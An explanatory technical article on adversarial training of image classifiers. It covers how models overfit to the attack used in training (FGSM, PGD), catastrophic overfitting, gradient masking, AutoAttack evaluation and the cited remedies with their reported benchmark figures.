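# Overfitting of adversarial training to its training attack, and weighting schemes meant to reduce it

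## What is adversarial training, and what does overfitting to an attack mean?

Adversarial training makes neural networks, mostly image classifiers, harder to fool. An attack algorithm alters training inputs so that the model gets them wrong, and the model is then trained to get these altered inputs, called adversarial examples, right. A typical adversarial example is a photograph of a cat with pixel changes too small to notice, which the model labels as a dog. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) note in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* that the strongest widely adopted defences for vision models still rely on adversarial training or on purification, which cleans an input before the model classifies it.

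An adversarially trained model learns only from the examples that one attack algorithm produces, and it can come to resist that algorithm much better than it resists others. This weakness is called overfitting to the training attack. Several proposed remedies put weights on parts of the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Judging them requires a precise description of what the attack does and what counts as overfitting.

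### Attacks within a budget

An attack needs a limit, since an unlimited one could replace an image of a cat with an image of a dog. The usual limit is a perturbation budget, written ε, which caps the change to any single input value. Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the common budget of 8/255 lets an attack raise or lower each value by up to eight levels.

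Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which spends the whole budget in one step:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the clean image, $y$ its correct label, $f_\theta$ the model with parameters $\theta$, and $\delta$ the perturbation that the attack adds to $x$. The loss $\ell$ grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. Its gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ is the rate at which the loss changes with each input value. The sign function replaces each rate with +1 if it is positive, −1 if it is negative, and 0 if it is zero.

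If the loss were linear in the input, no other perturbation within the budget could raise it more than this attack does. The attack shifts the output of a linear unit with $n$ inputs and average weight magnitude $m$ by $\varepsilon m n$, so the shift grows with the number of inputs even though no single input moves by more than $\varepsilon$. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 colour pictures, has 3,072 values, so at a budget of 8/255 the shift is about 96 times the average weight magnitude.

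Networks are not linear, however, and the gradient at the clean image may point the wrong way a few levels further on. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\, \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta^{(t)}), y)\big)\Big)$$

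The superscript $t$ counts the steps, and $\alpha$ is the size of each step. The clip operation is the "projection" in the attack's name. It resets any entry of $\delta$ above ε to ε and any entry below −ε to −ε. Suppose that ε is eight levels, α is two, and one colour value is already seven levels above its original. If the gradient there is positive, the step raises it to nine and clipping returns it to eight. If the gradient is negative at the next step, the value drops to six. Most versions start from a random $\delta^{(0)}$ inside the budget, and some run the whole attack from several random starts and keep the most damaging result. The number after the name is the number of steps, so PGD-10 has ten.

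(Despite the "descent" in its name, the attack climbs. It is descent on the negative of the loss.)

### Training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard mathematical form:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big]$$

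The budget $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$ means that no entry of $\delta$ exceeds ε in size. For the inner maximum, the attack searches for the allowed perturbation with the highest loss for the current model. For the outer minimum, training searches for parameters that make this worst loss small on average over the data distribution $D$. In practice the two alternate. For each batch of images, the attack runs against the current weights to raise the loss, then one ordinary training update lowers the loss on the resulting images. The update changes the model slightly, so the next batch needs fresh adversarial examples. An attack with N steps makes training roughly N times slower, according to *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020), so it is tempting to use few steps, or only one.

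If adversarial training computed the exact inner maximum, a small maximum loss for an image would guarantee that no allowed perturbation could fool the model on that image, whatever algorithm the attacker used. But nobody computes the exact maximum. The loss of a deep network is a highly irregular function of its input, and PGD moves from a starting point to a nearby point where the loss is high. That loss may be lower than the true maximum, and the training update uses only the point PGD found.

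Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do significantly better than PGD, so a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks. They also granted that PGD might miss isolated points with much higher loss. The experiment is good evidence that restarting PGD adds little, but it is weaker evidence about attacks that maximize a different loss function, adapt their step size or use no gradients, because every run used the same loss and the same step rule.

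### Measuring overfitting to an attack

Robust accuracy is the share of test items that a model classifies correctly under a stated attack, and it depends on which attack is used. For example, the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained against seven-step PGD had an accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD, all with the same perturbation budget. Any misclassification an attack produces within the budget is a real failure, but the attack may miss others, so robust accuracy under any attack is an upper bound on accuracy under a perfect attack.

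Overfitting to the attack then has a simple measure:

$$G = \mathrm{RA}(\text{training attack}) - \mathrm{RA}(\text{strongest known attack})$$

Both robust accuracies (RA) are measured on the same model and items, with the same budget. The strongest known attack is usually a collection of attacks, and an item counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. If the collection includes the training attack, G cannot be negative.

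As an invented example, take two models, both trained with PGD-10 at 8/255, and test them on the same 1,000 images.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct under PGD-10 | 500 | 560 |
| Correct under the strongest known attack | 470 | 430 |
| G | 3 points | 13 points |

Model B is at least four points worse than model A against an attacker with the full collection, but someone who tests only with PGD-10 will conclude that it is six points better. Model B's gap is thirteen points, ten more than model A's.

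G means little without the accuracy under the second attack, because a model with no robustness scores zero under both attacks and so has a G of zero. G is also only a lower bound on the gap that a perfect attack would reveal, and it can grow when someone invents a better attack. Some of the gap may have nothing to do with training, since a ten-step attack is weaker than a long and varied one against almost any model. Comparing G between models under the same pair of attacks, as in the table, partly separates the effect of training from the limits of the weaker attack.

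The gap can become large through gradient masking, where a model's gradients fail to guide an attack to adversarial examples that exist within the budget. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, divided the logits of an existing CIFAR-10 defence by a constant. Logits are the raw class scores that a network turns into probabilities, and dividing them by a constant changes none of the model's decisions. Before the division, PGD was nearly useless because the model was so confident that its gradient was computed as zero for almost every input value. Afterwards, PGD gave a much more accurate picture of the model's weakness. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list signs of masking, including one-step attacks that beat multi-step ones and attacks without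 access to gradients that beat attacks with access. They found that seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference relied on masked gradients, and they broke six of the seven completely. They did not find masking in PGD adversarial training.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced, is the usual stand-in for the "strongest known attack" on image classifiers. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, so that a defender has nothing to tune:

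- APGD-CE, a version of PGD on the usual cross-entropy loss that halves its step size when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far;
- APGD-DLR, the same algorithm on a loss that does not change when the logits are rescaled;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class;
- Square Attack, which changes square patches at random and uses no gradients.

Across 49 deterministic defences, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, and the drop exceeded 30 percentage points in eight cases, according to the summary in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026). Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimal test, not as the ultimate attack. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. The leaderboard also accepts evaluations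 with attacks designed for one specific defence, because new defences could over-adapt to AutoAttack too.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, show why the second measurement is worth running. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalizes differences between a model's outputs on clean and perturbed versions of an image. They used it to train models on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, changing only the random seed between runs. One model had 24.4% accuracy under PGD-10 and 20.3% under AutoAttack. Another had 28.7% under PGD-10 but only 10.4% under AutoAttack. Square Attack alone reduced the second model's accuracy to 12.2%. Square Attack uses no gradients, so its being much more effective than PGD, which has full access to them, is one of the signs of masking. TRADES trains against its own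 variant of PGD, so the differences between PGD-10 and AutoAttack accuracy here are similar to G but not exactly G.

### What overfitting to an attack is not

Robust overfitting, despite the similar name, concerns the difference in a model's accuracy between training and test data under the same attack. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a CIFAR-10 network against PGD-10 and kept testing it with that attack. Robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while robust accuracy on training images kept rising. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) explicitly defines the corresponding measure as robust accuracy on training data minus robust accuracy on test data under one attack. A model can have a large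 gap of this kind and a G close to zero, or the reverse. Rice and colleagues recommend stopping training early to limit the drop on test data.

Catastrophic overfitting, by contrast, is the most extreme form of overfitting to the attack, and it arises in training with a one-step attack. When Wong and colleagues trained with plain FGSM at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the network classified 85.18% of clean images correctly and 0.00% under a 50-step PGD attack. The collapse is sudden. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) reports a run in which, around epoch 13 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), accuracy under FGSM jumped on both training and test images while accuracy under PGD-10 dropped. G then rises to nearly the full accuracy under the training attack. Rice and colleagues point out that a stronger attack reveals catastrophic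 overfitting on the training images, whereas robust overfitting does not show up on them. They also found that FGSM training that avoids the collapse can still suffer robust overfitting.

A trained model may also fail against kinds of change that its training never included, such as rotations, or perturbations limited in total size rather than per value. These changes lie outside the set over which the inner maximum is taken, so even a perfect solution of the min-max problem does not guarantee robustness to them, and a failure against them is not evidence that the training attack worked poorly. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) treats robustness to attacks that the defender does not know in advance as a separate research problem, called unforeseen robustness. *Auto-ART* (2026) reviews a benchmark of 16 models, nine attack types and 20 strengths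 in which worst-case robustness fell below random guessing. G deliberately excludes such failures by holding the budget fixed.

### Segmentation scores and the place of the weights

Some of the work on weighted attacks concerns semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns a class such as "road" or "pedestrian" to every pixel of an image. Robust accuracy is then the share of pixels still classified correctly under attack, but it can be misleadingly high when one class covers most of the image. The mean intersection over union (mIoU) corrects for this by averaging a score over the classes. The score for a class is the number of pixels that belong to it in both the prediction and the true labelling, divided by the number that belong to it in at least one of them. If 90 of 100 pixels are road, ten are pedestrian and the model predicts "road" everywhere, pixel accuracy is 90%, but the scores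 are 0.9 for road and 0 for pedestrian, so mIoU is 45%. An attack can target either metric, as *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) discusses, and the most damaging perturbation for one may not be the most damaging for the other.

The min-max problem uses loss terms both to build the perturbation and to train the model, and a weighting scheme can act at either point. Attack weighting applies weights while the attack builds the perturbation, which changes the resulting adversarial example. In segmentation, all the pixels of an image share a single $\delta$, and their loss terms may favour different changes to it, so giving some pixels more weight shifts $\delta$ towards increasing their loss. *SegPGD* (2022) sets these weights according to whether the model currently classifies each pixel correctly. Training-loss weighting leaves the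 attack unchanged and sets how much each finished example counts when the parameters $\theta$ are updated. Goodfellow and colleagues already used a simple form of it, with half the loss on clean images and half on their FGSM versions. Training-loss weights can affect later adversarial examples only indirectly, by changing the model used to generate them.

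## Why can a model learn to resist one attack without becoming robust?

Adversarial training lowers the loss at whatever point the attack returns, and the worst loss within the budget may lie somewhere else. If Γ stands for the difference, then

$$\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta_{\mathrm{attack}}), y) \;=\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y) \;-\; \Gamma(\theta)$$

Training measures only the left-hand side. A weight update can reduce it by reducing the maximum, which makes the model more robust, or by increasing Γ, which means changing the network so that the attack searches less effectively. Li, Liu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Overfitting or Underfitting?* that nothing in the usual procedure counters the increase in Γ, since every update lowers the loss and none strengthens the attack.

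One experiment tested whether this happens by training a CIFAR-10 network with FGSM and trying its perturbations on a second network, trained separately with PGD-10. For a while the perturbations became more damaging to the second network. At epoch 21 they suddenly did no more damage than random noise, and in the same epoch the first network's accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 44.36% to 0%. So the FGSM-trained network's gradients had stopped producing strong perturbations, and the network had not become good at resisting them.

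Training on the exact inner maximum would prevent this, but *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) notes that computing it is NP-complete for piecewise-linear networks. The paper describes an alternative, certified training, which minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case loss. A low upper bound implies robustness, whereas an attack gives only a lower bound. However, the upper bounds that are quick to compute are loose, and training on them considerably lowers accuracy on clean images.

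### One-step training, batch by batch

FGSM is the easiest attack to disable because it takes a single full-budget step without evaluating the loss where it lands. Suppose the loss along the FGSM direction is 0.5 at the clean image, rises to 4 at a distance of two levels, and falls to 0.3 at eight levels, the full budget. The gradient at the clean image correctly points uphill, but FGSM steps over the peak and returns a point with a lower loss than the clean image, so the next weight update has almost nothing to correct. PGD with two-level steps would reach the peak on its first step.

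Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli recorded how such a surface forms. They resumed the FGSM run that collapsed around epoch 13, with an 18-layer network at 8/255, from epoch 12 and tested it batch by batch for four epochs of 196 batches each. For the first 140 batches, the network resisted PGD-10, and a full FGSM step lowered accuracy more than a shorter step in the same direction. Between batches 140 and 392, accuracy under PGD-10 fell to zero, while accuracy under FGSM rose to roughly the same level for every step length, so the FGSM direction no longer led to errors at any distance.

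The errors had moved closer to the clean images. DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary, found shorter and shorter perturbations. It also needed more iterations to find them, a sign that the boundary had become more complicated. After batch 392, the input gradient grew quickly and a new class boundary appeared between the clean image and the end of the FGSM step. From then on, steps of about a fifth of the full length were the most effective.

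In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern by varying the step length of the test attack. A collapsed model trained at 8/255 failed badly against FGSM steps of 2/255 but resisted steps of 6/255. They call this epsilon overfitting, because the model fits the particular step length used in training. It also explains why a collapsed model can be more accurate on FGSM examples than on clean images. The network widens the correctly classified region around the point where the step lands, while the region around the clean image shrinks.

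The collapse looks instantaneous in a log that records one number per epoch. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved checkpoints much more often and found that the cosine similarity between the FGSM direction and a PGD direction first declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches. Robustness collapsed only after this decline. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, accuracy under PGD-10 dropped from 44% to 11% while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The rise makes sense because a network whose attack has become harmless is in effect training on clean images.

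The model ends up with gradient masking, which can make attacks other than FGSM overestimate its robustness too. While the accuracy of Pan's model under PGD-10 collapsed, its accuracy under a three-step PGD attack with steps of 2/255 rose to 86%. Anyone who monitored training with that shorter attack would have concluded that the model was improving.

Pan's measurements suggest that the training loss may merely fail to penalize the collapse, rather than reward it. Pan interpolated linearly from a running average of the weights to the current weights, recomputing the FGSM examples at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along every path and was no lower at the collapsed end than at the robust end. On the paths recorded after the collapse, PGD-10 accuracy lost 69–77% of its value. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the loss.

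This usefully corrects the idea that training drives a model towards masking, but the percentages may understate the change in loss. Pan's protocol smooths the labels heavily, which keeps the cross-entropy loss from falling much below 1.5 even for a perfect ten-class classifier. If the measured loss included that smoothing, a 7.5% change would be a sizeable part of the loss above that minimum. In Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's run, FGSM accuracy on the training images jumped at the collapse, which is also easier to explain if masking lowers the training loss somewhat.

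### The same failure with a different attack

The collapse can happen without a fixed step length. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli repeated the experiment with a single iteration of DeepFool, which chooses a separate step length for each image. At 8/255, accuracy under PGD-10 started to fall around epoch 36 and reached zero around epoch 65, while accuracy under the training attack rose. Training with FGSM also brought PGD-10 accuracy to zero, but faster.

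The geometry was different, though. The perturbations shrank, no new boundary appeared along the attack direction, and longer perturbations always did more damage than shorter ones. DeepFool estimates the distance to the nearest boundary by dividing the classifier's margin by its slope, so a steep slope at the image yields a short step, and Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli recorded a sudden increase in the size of the input gradient. DeepFool therefore stopped before it reached the errors, whereas FGSM overshot them. Both collapses have a large Γ, but the shape of the loss surface that produces it depends on how the attack uses the gradient.

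### Curvature, concentrated gradients and backdoors

Most explanations of the FGSM collapse start from curvature. A single gradient predicts the loss at the end of a long step only if the loss is nearly linear along the step. Teymourian and colleagues used this to build an early warning, comparing the gradients at the start and end of the FGSM step. In one run the two began to diverge around batch 3775, some 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. This timing supports the curvature explanation, since the surface bent before robustness disappeared, but it does not explain why the surface started to bend then.

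Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, look at the gradient itself. FGSM moves every input value by the full budget, including values where the gradient is almost zero. They argue that this becomes dangerous when a few values carry most of the gradient $g$, and they measure its spread with a quantity from quantum mechanics, the participation ratio:

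$$\mathrm{PR}_1 = \left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2, \qquad \cos(\text{angle between } g \text{ and the FGSM step}) = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{PR}_1}{d}}$$

Here $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute entries of $g$, $\|g\|_2$ is its ordinary length and $d$ is the number of input values. The ratio ranges from 1, when only one entry of $g$ is nonzero, to $d$, when all entries have equal magnitude. If 48 of the 3,072 entries for a CIFAR-10 image have equal magnitude and the rest are negligible, the ratio is about 48, the cosine is about one eighth, and the FGSM step points about 83 degrees away from the gradient.

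In Mehouachi and Jabari's CIFAR-10 runs, the ratio dropped sharply when the collapse began. Training did not collapse when the limit was on the total size of the perturbation, which allows a step straight along the gradient. Both results fit their account, but because the drop coincided with the collapse, it could as easily be an effect as a cause.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead relate FGSM collapse to backdoor attacks in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*. In a backdoor attack, someone plants a small pattern, the trigger, in some training images so that the network later assigns a chosen class to any image that contains it. A related technique perturbs all the training images but keeps the correct labels, so that the network learns the perturbations and does badly on clean images. Zhao and colleagues argue that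 FGSM collapse is a weak version of this second technique. They propose that FGSM perturbations come to carry a faint pattern specific to the correct class, and that the network reads the class from this pattern through a pathway separate from the one that processes the image.

Their main experiments use CIFAR-10 and a budget of 16/255, twice the usual size:

- They tracked the average FGSM direction for each class and added a penalty for perturbations that resemble it. Without the penalty, random-start FGSM training ended with 0% accuracy under PGD-10. With it, training did not collapse and ended at 34.0%, with 14.8% under AutoAttack.
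- They trained collapsed networks on clean images for one epoch, a standard way to remove a backdoor. Updating all the weights rescued all three runs in their main comparison, although they report that the collapse tends to return.
- They found that collapsed networks contain some weights unusually far from their layer's average. A penalty on such weights kept all three runs stable, with a final AutoAttack accuracy of 15.7%. An ordinary penalty on large weights did not prevent the collapse.
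- They applied the same weight penalty to networks trained on perturbed "unlearnable" data. With perturbations of 6/255 it raised clean accuracy from about 10% to 86.5%, but with perturbations of 8/255 it reached only 46.6%.

The first experiment is the most direct because it targets the supposed trigger, but it does not prove that a trigger exists. The penalty also makes the perturbations within a class more varied, which might help for other reasons. Two of Zhao and colleagues' own measurements also fit poorly with the trigger explanation. Perturbations from a healthy network separated clearly by class, while those from a collapsed network overlapped completely, so any class pattern in the latter must be a small part of the perturbation. Perturbations within a class were also more alike in PGD training, which did not collapse, than in FGSM training. Zhao and colleagues suggest that PGD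 finds directions related to the content of the class. If so, similarity within a class cannot be what makes a perturbation act as a trigger.

In each account, the collapsed network still classifies clean images well, but adversarial examples lie close to those images, and a single step along the gradient at the clean image no longer reaches them. The accounts could describe the same event at different levels, since a network that relies on a faint pattern in the perturbation would need a loss surface that bends sharply where the pattern appears.

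The explanations differ on what should prevent the collapse. If curvature is the cause, straightening the surface along the step should be enough, whatever patterns the perturbations contain. If concentrated gradients are the cause, changing the shape of the step should be enough, without noise or a penalty. If the backdoor account is right, removing the class pattern should work even with full-length FGSM steps. A sharper test of that account would be to add a perturbation computed for one image to other images of the same class. If the account holds, a collapsed network should classify those images better than before. The DeepFool result fits the backdoor account least well, because a network can resist ever smaller perturbations without using any information in them.

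### Remedies and what they say about the cause

The remedy that needs the least extra computation is a random start, which Wong and colleagues introduced. It adds random noise within the budget, takes the FGSM step from there, and clips the result. One explanation for why it works is that clipping leaves a shorter perturbation on average. Step length clearly matters. With the budget fixed at 8/255, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's plain FGSM training ended at 36.4% accuracy under a strong PGD attack with steps of 5/255, but collapsed to 0.1% with steps of 6/255. Direction matters too, because when they stretched random-start perturbations to the full FGSM length, training still avoided the collapse if the original step was at most three quarters of the budget.

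Varying the perturbations is not enough to prevent the collapse. Another variant computed the gradient at one random point and added the step to a different one. The perturbations were about as varied as before, yet the collapse came earlier the further apart the two points were. Leaving out the final clipping did help. It raised accuracy under the strong PGD attack from 43.6% to 47.6% and kept training stable up to a budget of 11/255 instead of 8/255. De Palma and colleagues describe N-FGSM, which also leaves out the clipping and draws noise from a larger range, typically twice the budget.

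Smoothness penalties penalize curvature directly. GradAlign, the best known, adds a term to the training loss that favors similar gradients at different points within the perturbation budget. This requires extra gradient computations, which make training much slower.

Mehouachi and Jabari's remedy changes the shape of the step instead:

$$\delta_p = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g)\left(\frac{|g|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q-1}, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1$$

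As $p$ goes to infinity, this becomes FGSM. At $p=2$, it is a step along the gradient. In between, values with small gradients move less. With a fixed $p$, training on CIFAR-10 collapsed when $p$ was about 32 or higher, while low values kept training stable but made the model less robust. The adaptive version therefore picks $p$ for each image, using a lower value when the gradient is more concentrated.

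A lower $p$ also shortens the step, which makes its effect harder to interpret. When all 3,072 values have equal gradients, a budget of eight levels moves each value by about 6.2 levels at $p=32$ and 4.8 at $p=16$. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's plain FGSM training failed at six levels but not at five. They used a different network, so the similarity between these step sizes may be a coincidence, but shorter steps could account for much of what a fixed $p$ achieves.

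Mehouachi and Jabari compared their method with others using the protocol of a 2026 benchmark for fast adversarial training. The figures below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with an 18-layer network, averaged over three seeds. Training time is relative to FGSM.

| Training method | PGD-50 accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42.5 | 37.3 | 1.00 |
| FGSM with random start | 48.3 | 43.1 | 0.95 |
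| N-FGSM (larger noise, no clipping) | 53.1 | 47.8 | 0.97 |
| GradAlign (smoothness penalty) | 52.9 | 48.0 | 2.81 |
| Adaptive $p$ | 52.0 | 46.8 | 1.02 |
| Adaptive $p$, noisy start, consistency term | 56.1 | 49.6 | 1.42 |
| Multi-step PGD with averaged weights | 54.2 | 50.5 | 3.52 |

(The consistency term penalizes differences between the logits before and after the step. FGSM does not score zero because the protocol tests the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy on validation images, so it can pick one from before a collapse.)

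Larger noise does as well as the smoothness penalty here with about a third of the computation. The last two rows are the most relevant to overfitting to an attack. The combined one-step method beats multi-step training by two points under PGD-50 but loses to it by one point under AutoAttack. Its accuracy drops by 6.5 points between the two tests, compared with 3.7 for multi-step training. A remedy can therefore prevent the collapse and still leave a model that is less robust than its PGD accuracy suggests.

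The differences between remedies grow at larger budgets. In Mehouachi and Jabari's own setup, with a wider network and a budget of 16/255, AutoAttack accuracy was 0% for both plain and random-start FGSM, 22.5% for N-FGSM and 25.9% for adaptive $p$. Under a strong PGD attack, N-FGSM scored 25.1% and adaptive $p$ scored 37.2%. Much of adaptive $p$'s apparent lead again comes from using PGD, the weaker test, although clean accuracies suggest that the PGD and AutoAttack figures come from different training runs.

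None of these remedies works reliably across settings. For random-start FGSM at 8/255 on the same architecture, Mehouachi and Jabari report 35.8% accuracy under AutoAttack and 0% under PGD. The two figures cannot describe the same models, and most likely random starts are close to failure at that budget. GradAlign reached 26.2% under PGD at 16/255 in Mehouachi and Jabari's experiments but collapsed in all three of Zhao and colleagues' runs at that budget. Adaptive $p$ also collapsed late in training on CIFAR-100 under the benchmark protocol, at the setting chosen for CIFAR-10.

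Pan's remedy reverses collapses after they happen. When PGD-10 accuracy on validation images falls more than eight points below its best, the weights are reset to their running average, which changes more slowly than the weights. Pan applied this to a strong one-step method that had collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs. With the reset, all four runs stayed robust, at 50.5% under AutoAttack, level with multi-step training. The timing of the reset matters. On one seed, a threshold of ten points instead of eight delayed it by an epoch, and the run ended at 7.9%. The reset also depends on PGD-10 accuracy falling when the model collapses. Pan reports one failed run of the underlying method in which PGD-10 validation accuracy stayed high although the model had lost its robustness on the test set.

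### From one step to many

The loophole carries over to training with multi-step PGD, because PGD also returns a lower bound on the worst loss, so updates can still increase Γ. Li, Liu and colleagues found some sign of this with PGD-5, as the difference between the losses reached by PGD-20 and PGD-5 kept growing during training. For a network trained with PGD-10, they report that accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 47.4% at epoch 30 to 31.7% at epoch 200. They attribute the decline mainly to weakening perturbations. But the figures are for test images, and robust overfitting would produce a similar decline even if the attack stayed strong.

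Masking can also appear suddenly in multi-step training, at least with TRADES. In the unstable runs that Li, Liang and colleagues studied, accuracy on perturbed training images briefly exceeded accuracy on clean ones, as also happens in FGSM collapse. They flagged a run when its PGD-10 accuracy was at least eight points above its accuracy under Square Attack. On CIFAR-100, they flagged seven of ten seeds with a batch size of 256 and a weight of 3 on the robustness term, and none after doubling either the batch size or the weight. Some unstable runs recovered without intervention, which FGSM-trained networks rarely do. Li, Liang and colleagues suspect the cause is the TRADES loss, whose robustness term ignores the label, so the result may not extend to ordinary PGD training.

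The kind of gradient masking that defeats FGSM should not defeat PGD. FGSM takes one long step, so it can miss errors that lie between the starting point and where it lands. PGD recomputes the gradient along the way, and its first step may land among those errors. To defeat ten steps, the gradients would have to point the wrong way in many places, including wherever the random start falls. De Palma and colleagues also note that multi-step training produces networks whose outputs are closer to linear near the data, which leaves less of the curvature that masking depends on.

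The remedies for one-step training help less with PGD, for the same reasons. PGD usually has a random start already, and a smoothness penalty would mostly duplicate the effect of the extra steps. With either remedy, all the steps still follow the gradient of the same loss. If some adversarial examples lie in directions where that loss rises slowly at first, PGD can miss them from every starting point, and training on its output then doesn't push the model to classify them correctly.

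## How far does training with multi-step PGD overfit to PGD?

Networks trained with multi-step PGD overfit to it only slightly. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, such a network's test accuracy is typically about 50% under PGD-20 and three to five percentage points lower under AutoAttack. Mądry and colleagues predicted a similar result when they proposed PGD training.

### The first-order adversary argument

Mądry and colleagues start their argument from the restart experiment, in which PGD runs from 100,000 random points around an image ended at similar losses. The end points were about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. On the straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. The loss surface therefore has many separate peaks of nearly equal height.

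If the peaks of the loss are about equally high, any attack that follows gradients of the loss should end up about as high as PGD does, and training that lowers the peaks PGD finds should lower the others too. This is why Mądry and colleagues call PGD a "universal" first-order adversary, where "first-order" means that it uses gradients but no higher derivatives. They compare the idea to cryptography, where security is guaranteed only against attackers with limited computing power.

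The argument also requires each weight update to reduce the worst-case loss, although the update uses the loss at only one perturbed version of each image. Danskin's theorem guarantees this reduction if the loss is smooth and the perturbation maximizes it exactly. Standard networks trained with PGD meet neither condition. Mądry and colleagues instead cite their training curves, where the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily. But PGD produced those examples, so part of the fall could have come from PGD finding weaker perturbations as training went on.

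Their CIFAR-10 tests were also fairly narrow, since every strong attack was a version of PGD. Besides FGSM and ordinary PGD, they ran 30 steps of PGD on a margin loss, which compares the correct logit with the highest wrong one. Accuracy was 46.8%, a point higher than under PGD-20. Perturbations computed on other networks were much weaker and left accuracy at 64.2% or more. These results fit the conjecture, but some later work treats it as settled. *Towards Sharper First-Order Adversary with Quantized Gradients* (2020) describes PGD as "shown to be the universal first-order adversary" and infers that PGD training protects against any first-order attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) is more careful and says only that Mądry and colleagues argued for universality.

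### PGD accuracy against AutoAttack accuracy

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a broader test, on networks that other researchers had released, and also ran plain PGD with 100 steps and five restarts. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results, in percent. The last row is a defence by Wang and Zhang (2019) that looked strong until it was tested with AutoAttack. The networks differ in size, so the table is not a fair comparison of training methods.

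| Defence | Developers' own test | PGD-100, five restarts | APGD, same loss and restarts | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 47.0 | 44.8 | 44.6 | 44.0 |
| TRADES | 56.4 | 55.2 | 55.1 | 53.1 |
| PGD training, stopped early | 58 | 56.8 | 56.8 | 53.4 |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 26.9 |

The three standard networks are between 3.0 and 4.6 points less accurate under AutoAttack than in the developers' own test. Wang and Zhang's network is 40 points less accurate and falls from the best in the table to the worst. Running PGD for longer would not have exposed this weakness, since 100 steps gave a higher accuracy than the developers had reported. Square Attack would not have exposed it either, since it left accuracy at 66.8%. Two other gradient-based attacks did, with APGD on the DLR loss leaving 36.6% accuracy and FAB leaving 31.8%. Targeting one wrong class at a time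 with each attack lowered these figures to 29.7% and 29.1%.

Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks on some other defences. Xiao and colleagues (2020) reported 52.4% accuracy for a network that computes a discontinuous function, which makes its gradients unreliable. Targeted APGD reduced the accuracy to 32.3%, and Square Attack reduced it to 20.4%. When Croce and Hein allowed Square Attack more queries and restarts, accuracy fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. Targeted APGD alone would have shown that both defences were weaker than reported, but it would have made this one look much more robust than it is.

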